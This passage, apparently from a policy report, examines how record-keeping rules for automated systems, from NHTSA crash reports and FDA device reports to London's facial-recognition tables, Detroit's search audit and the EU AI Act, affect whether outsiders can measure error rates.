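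Some of the counts are also unreliable. NHTSA warns that companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the data. An amendment in force since 16 June 2025 also significantly eased some of the reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, so a fall in reports after that date would not necessarily mean that the roads had become safer.

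The order was due to expire in April 2026. That May, NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate the reports for three years, with modifications, in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Federal agencies use "reinstatement" when an earlier approval has run out, so even a well-known reporting duty can lapse. The consumer group Consumer Reports urged the agency to keep the reports mandatory in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

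Companies can also file a misleading report. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. Because the report was compulsory, the authorities could punish the omission. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

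### Two million device reports a year

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must file reports too. The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year and puts most of them in a public database, but it warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the reports don't include how many times doctors used the device.

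Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. If a program that reads brain scans misses a stroke and the doctor who trusts it misses the stroke too, the hospital may never realise there is anything to report.

For years the FDA also let some manufacturers send summaries of certain malfunctions to a database that the public couldn't see. Kaiser Health News revealed the practice in 2019. In 2016 the public database received reports of 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA then ended the programme and released the old reports. The manufacturers had followed the rules and the regulator had the records, but doctors and patients learned of the problem from a journalist.

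A common objection to compulsory reports is that people will write less candidly if a lawyer may later read their reports. A nurse might describe a machine's failure in detail to her manager but send the regulator one vague sentence. Aviation deals with this partly through a confidential scheme run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. A police force could offer similar protection to an analyst who reports that she picked the wrong man from a face search. The protection should cover only her account of why she made the mistake, because keeping the search itself secret would deprive the man of the evidence he needed to clear his name.

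### Four and a half million faces in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) keeps the most informative public record of any police face-recognition programme described so far. The Met sets up cameras in busy streets and compares passing faces with a watchlist, which currently has about 18,000 people on it. If a face gets a similarity score of at least 0.64 against one on the list, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

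The Met publishes a row of data for each deployment, apparently under its own policy rather than a statute that prescribes the columns. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to roughly these totals:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 295 |
| Faces scanned (the Met's estimates) | 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
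| Arrests | 1,500 |

Seventeen false alerts are about one for every 270,000 faces, or one for every 170 alerts. The Met calculates its false alert rate per face scanned. Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against the technology, argues that this makes the software look much more accurate than it is. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and seven of the eight alerts were false, but the false alert rate by the Met's measure was only 0.08 per cent.

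Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a commuter's chance of being wrongly flagged, and dividing them by the total number of alerts tells an officer how likely an alert is to be wrong. By either measure, the software performed far better in 2026 than on that day in 2020. Anyone can check this, because the Met publishes both totals.

The table leaves some doubt about the number of errors. The Met lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, probably because officers didn't establish who the person was, and none as false but unconfirmed. The 0.6 per cent error rate assumes that all 50 were true. If all were false, about 2.3 per cent of alerts would have been wrong, though neither extreme is likely.

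The Met's records also contain clerical mistakes. For a deployment in Bromley in September, the Met recorded seven alerts and four arrests but put zero in every column for true and false alerts. For one in Uxbridge, it gave a false-alert rate of 0.00008 per cent, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008 per cent. These mistakes hardly affect the totals, and outsiders can find them only because the Met publishes figures for each deployment separately.

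### Why London can count its false alerts

When an officer stops someone after a live facial recognition alert, the two of them can usually establish within minutes whether the software was right, so one record can hold both the use and its outcome. American detectives who search a database with an old photograph may not find out for months whether a match was right, and by then the case has passed to prosecutors and judges.

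The quick check also limits the harm from false alerts. In the year to September 2025, the software raised 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of the 10 people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

But a "true" alert means only that the software correctly matched someone to the watchlist. If a court had withdrawn a man's warrant and nobody had taken him off the list, the police might wrongly arrest him after a correct match. The table doesn't record what happened after an arrest. The Metropolitan Police said in October 2025 that its live cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests in total, and that more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. The rest weren't necessarily innocent, since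 some cases may have been unfinished and a person wanted by a court may not need a new charge.

The table also omits false negatives, the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match, a rate similar to the Met's, but the technology led directly to no arrests. Perhaps few wanted people took those trains, or perhaps the cameras missed them. The low false-match rate doesn't settle which, because a camera that never raised an alert would also have no false matches. Police could measure the misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past at known times.

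The table also omits people's ethnicity. BBC News reported in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that eight of the 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5 per cent of Londoners are. If the same was true of the people scanned, and the software was equally likely to make a mistake about anyone, the chance of eight or more of the 10 being Black would be about 4 in a million. If half of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be about 5 per cent, roughly the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The Met chooses where to put its cameras, so the true share could differ a lot from London's average. The Met could have observers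 estimate the share at a sample of deployments.

The Met deletes the biometric data of passers-by who don't match anyone on the watchlist, which protects millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A rule that made police keep such data would raise a serious privacy objection, but police need only a tally of faces to calculate a false-alert rate.

Publishing the figures has helped the Met as well as its critics. After winning a court case over its use of live face recognition, the force used its records to argue that the technology was accurate, citing 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

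The table covers only live cameras, not searches that compare a stored photograph with a database, the kind behind the wrongful arrests in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator audited five other police forces and found that they complied with data protection law more often in live use than in these retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator said significant improvements were still needed.

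### Detroit's review of six years of searches

Detroit had to review its retrospective searches because Robert Williams sued. His settlement with the city, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), imposes what are probably the most detailed record-keeping duties to result from a wrongful arrest.

The police department's Civil Rights Division had 180 days, until about the end of 2024, to audit past cases. It had to start with the log of search requests that the crime intelligence unit had kept since February 2017 and find every case up to August 2023 in which a face-recognition lead came before an arrest or a warrant. For each case, it had to check whether police had held a line-up and whether they had independent evidence against the person. If the arrest rested only on the lead, or only on the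 lead and a line-up, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that the audit was complete, but the spokesperson could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The settlement required a written audit log but didn't require the department to publish it. So the public doesn't know how many of the arrests lacked independent evidence, or whether the prosecutor reopened any cases.

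The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. This is odd, because the auditors would have needed a list of the arrests to do their job. The press office may not have known what records the Civil Rights Division had, or may have meant that nobody had updated the list since 2023.

Even a published audit would not show the rate of wrongful arrests, because police can arrest the right person without enough evidence. It would still make wrongful arrests considerably easier to find, since someone could recheck the cases with the weakest evidence first.

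The settlement's rules for new searches are stricter. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. The form they fill in records how many candidates the software returned, any changes they made to the probe image, and how many photographs of the suspect are in the database. The department must attach the lead report to any request for a warrant and give it to prosecutors if they bring charges. Many defendants in the United States never learned that police had run a search, and this rule should make that much less likely in Detroit.

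A civilian board receives weekly figures on searches and leads, and an annual report on how well the technology works. The department must keep an audit trail of who searched, when, for which case and why, but only for one year. That is too short to repeat the first review, which went back more than six years. Christopher Gatlin's charges in Missouri ended more than two years after the face search, so under a one-year rule the record of the search could have been deleted before anyone knew the search was wrong. The lead report in the case file would probably be kept longer, but an auditor can't work out the total number of searches from the files of cases that led to arrests.

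Detroit police have since almost stopped using the technology. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran 28 searches in 2024 and 9 in 2025, which was 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new policies. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, although police may also have solved fewer crimes.

Some searches may also have moved elsewhere. Detroit can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches on its behalf, and says it includes those requests in its reports to the board. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the agency quoted $1,000 for the records.

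Another objection to forms like Detroit's is that staff may fill them in for show. A captain can tick the box for "witness statements" on every form without reading any statements. New York's hiring audits, some of which used made-up data, had the same weakness. Longer forms are unlikely to help. An outside lawyer could reread 20 randomly chosen cases a year to check whether the evidence behind each tick existed. Officers would then have a reason to take the form seriously, because any of their cases might be chosen.

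### What five sets of rules require

Several newer AI laws require record-keeping. For five of them, the table shows whether someone outside the deployer and the vendor could calculate an error rate from the required records.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main records | Could an outsider calculate an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, serious-incident reports | No |
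| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Evidence of compliance, kept three years | No |
| California employment rules | In force since October 2025 | Data from automated decisions, kept four years | No, but a court or regulator could get part of the way |
| California law on AI police reports | In force since January 2026 | First AI draft and the recording behind it | Yes, if given access |
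| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Issued April 2025 | Public list of AI uses, impact assessments | No |

None of the five resembles the American mortgage law, which makes lenders report every application and lets the public see most of the details.

### System events in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, benefits, credit and hiring. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them to August 2028.

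Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. For most systems, the Act describes only what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and helping to monitor the system. But for remote biometric identification, which includes face searches by police, the logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

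If the police force in the invented case of Daniel Price had to follow Article 12, its log would contain the photograph of the thief, the name of the database and the name of the analyst. The log would not have to show that prosecutors later dropped the charge. The Act also doesn't expressly require the log to include photographs from searches that found no match, so an auditor might be unable to rerun those searches to look for false negatives.

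Under Articles 19 and 26, the vendor and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Many outcomes, like Gatlin's, take longer than that to emerge.

Article 26 also requires police to document each retrospective face search in the case file, show it to regulators on request, and send regulators annual reports on their use of these systems. This would fill one of the largest gaps in the American cases. But the reports go to regulators rather than the public, and police can leave out sensitive operational data.

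Article 72 comes closest to requiring records of outcomes. Vendors must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, including data that deployers may provide. A vendor of lending software could ask banks which borrowers repaid, and a good monitoring plan would probably include that. But the Act doesn't make the bank record whether a refusal was right, and it exempts sensitive operational data held by police. It requires records of system events, but largely leaves vendors and deployers to decide whether to connect them with outcomes.

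Article 73 requires vendors to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner for a death. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest might count. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the vendor and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. This would help if the police force recognised its mistake and connected it to the software. In Price's case, the detective knew he had the wrong man but thought a witness had misidentified him. Like the American device reports, these reports would count incidents but not how often the tools were used.

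The Act may not cover some of the best-documented failures. Its preamble says the definition of AI should exclude systems based only on rules that people wrote for a computer to run automatically. Michigan's decision trees and Australia's income averaging would probably be excluded.

### Cost and the small deployer

Keeping records costs money, which is a heavier burden for a village police force or a shop with 12 employees than for a large bank. Software can write most of a use log automatically. Recording outcomes costs more, because somebody has to find out what happened to each person.

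A small deployer could follow up a random sample instead. If a housing office checks 200 of its 5,000 automated decisions and finds 10 mistakes, the error rate is probably between about 2.4 and 9 per cent. That estimate is rough but good enough to tell a fairly reliable tool from one like Michigan's. A regulator could also ask 50 small employers to check 20 decisions each and combine the results. The combined figure would describe the software better than any single employer's figure, although it might hide one employer that used the software badly.

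### Compliance records in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 version would have required deployers to write regular impact assessments that included the measures they used to evaluate a system's performance. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. It drops the assessments but still requires companies to keep records of their compliance for three years.

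Proof that a company obeyed the law may not show that its tool works. A lender might prove that it sent every required notice, even though it refused thousands of people who would have repaid. Under the impact assessments, a company could still have chosen flattering measures and kept the results to itself. But it would have had to choose some measure of performance and write it down, and a court could later have ordered it to hand the assessment over.

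### Hiring data and police drafts in California

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulator has required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, including information about applicants and the results of the decisions. With those records, an investigator could compare how often a tool rejected older and younger applicants, if their ages were recorded or could be worked out. Derek Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get such data from employers that use Workday, and a clear duty to keep it at least makes it harder for an employer to say it no longer exists.

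The rule alone can't produce an error rate, because no employer knows how a rejected applicant would have done the job. It also gives the public no right to see the data. That is partly good, since four years of job applications contain a lot of private information and would be valuable to a thief. Governments already let approved researchers analyse sensitive data on secure computers and take away only totals. Economists studied credit scores in the confidential mortgage files without the public learning anyone's score, and a regulator could give researchers access to hiring data in the same way.

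California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, has applied since January 2026. An officer who uses AI to write a report must say so in the report. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which video or audio the software used.

These records include almost everything needed to measure errors. The disclosures let researchers count the reports, which gives a denominator for an error rate. Suppose a researcher compares 300 randomly chosen drafts with the recordings and finds a serious false statement in 30 of them, and that officers corrected 18 of those 30 drafts. The software would have made a serious error in 10 per cent of drafts, and 4 per cent of final reports would still contain one.

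However, the researcher would need permission. California police can usually withhold investigation files from the public, and the recordings may show victims and children. A defendant can ask for the draft in his own case but not for the other 299. Even with access, the researcher could not always distinguish the software's mistakes from the officer's, because Axon's program doesn't save officers' notes.

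### Federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses each year. It sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor its performance and let people appeal decisions that affect them. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

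The public list shows which tools an agency has, but not how many times its staff used them or how often the tools were wrong. Monitoring could produce an error rate, and appeals could reveal some of the outcomes. But the memorandum doesn't specify a log of each use, and an agency can monitor a system without publishing the results. The memorandum also doesn't bind the state and local bodies that run most American police forces and unemployment offices.
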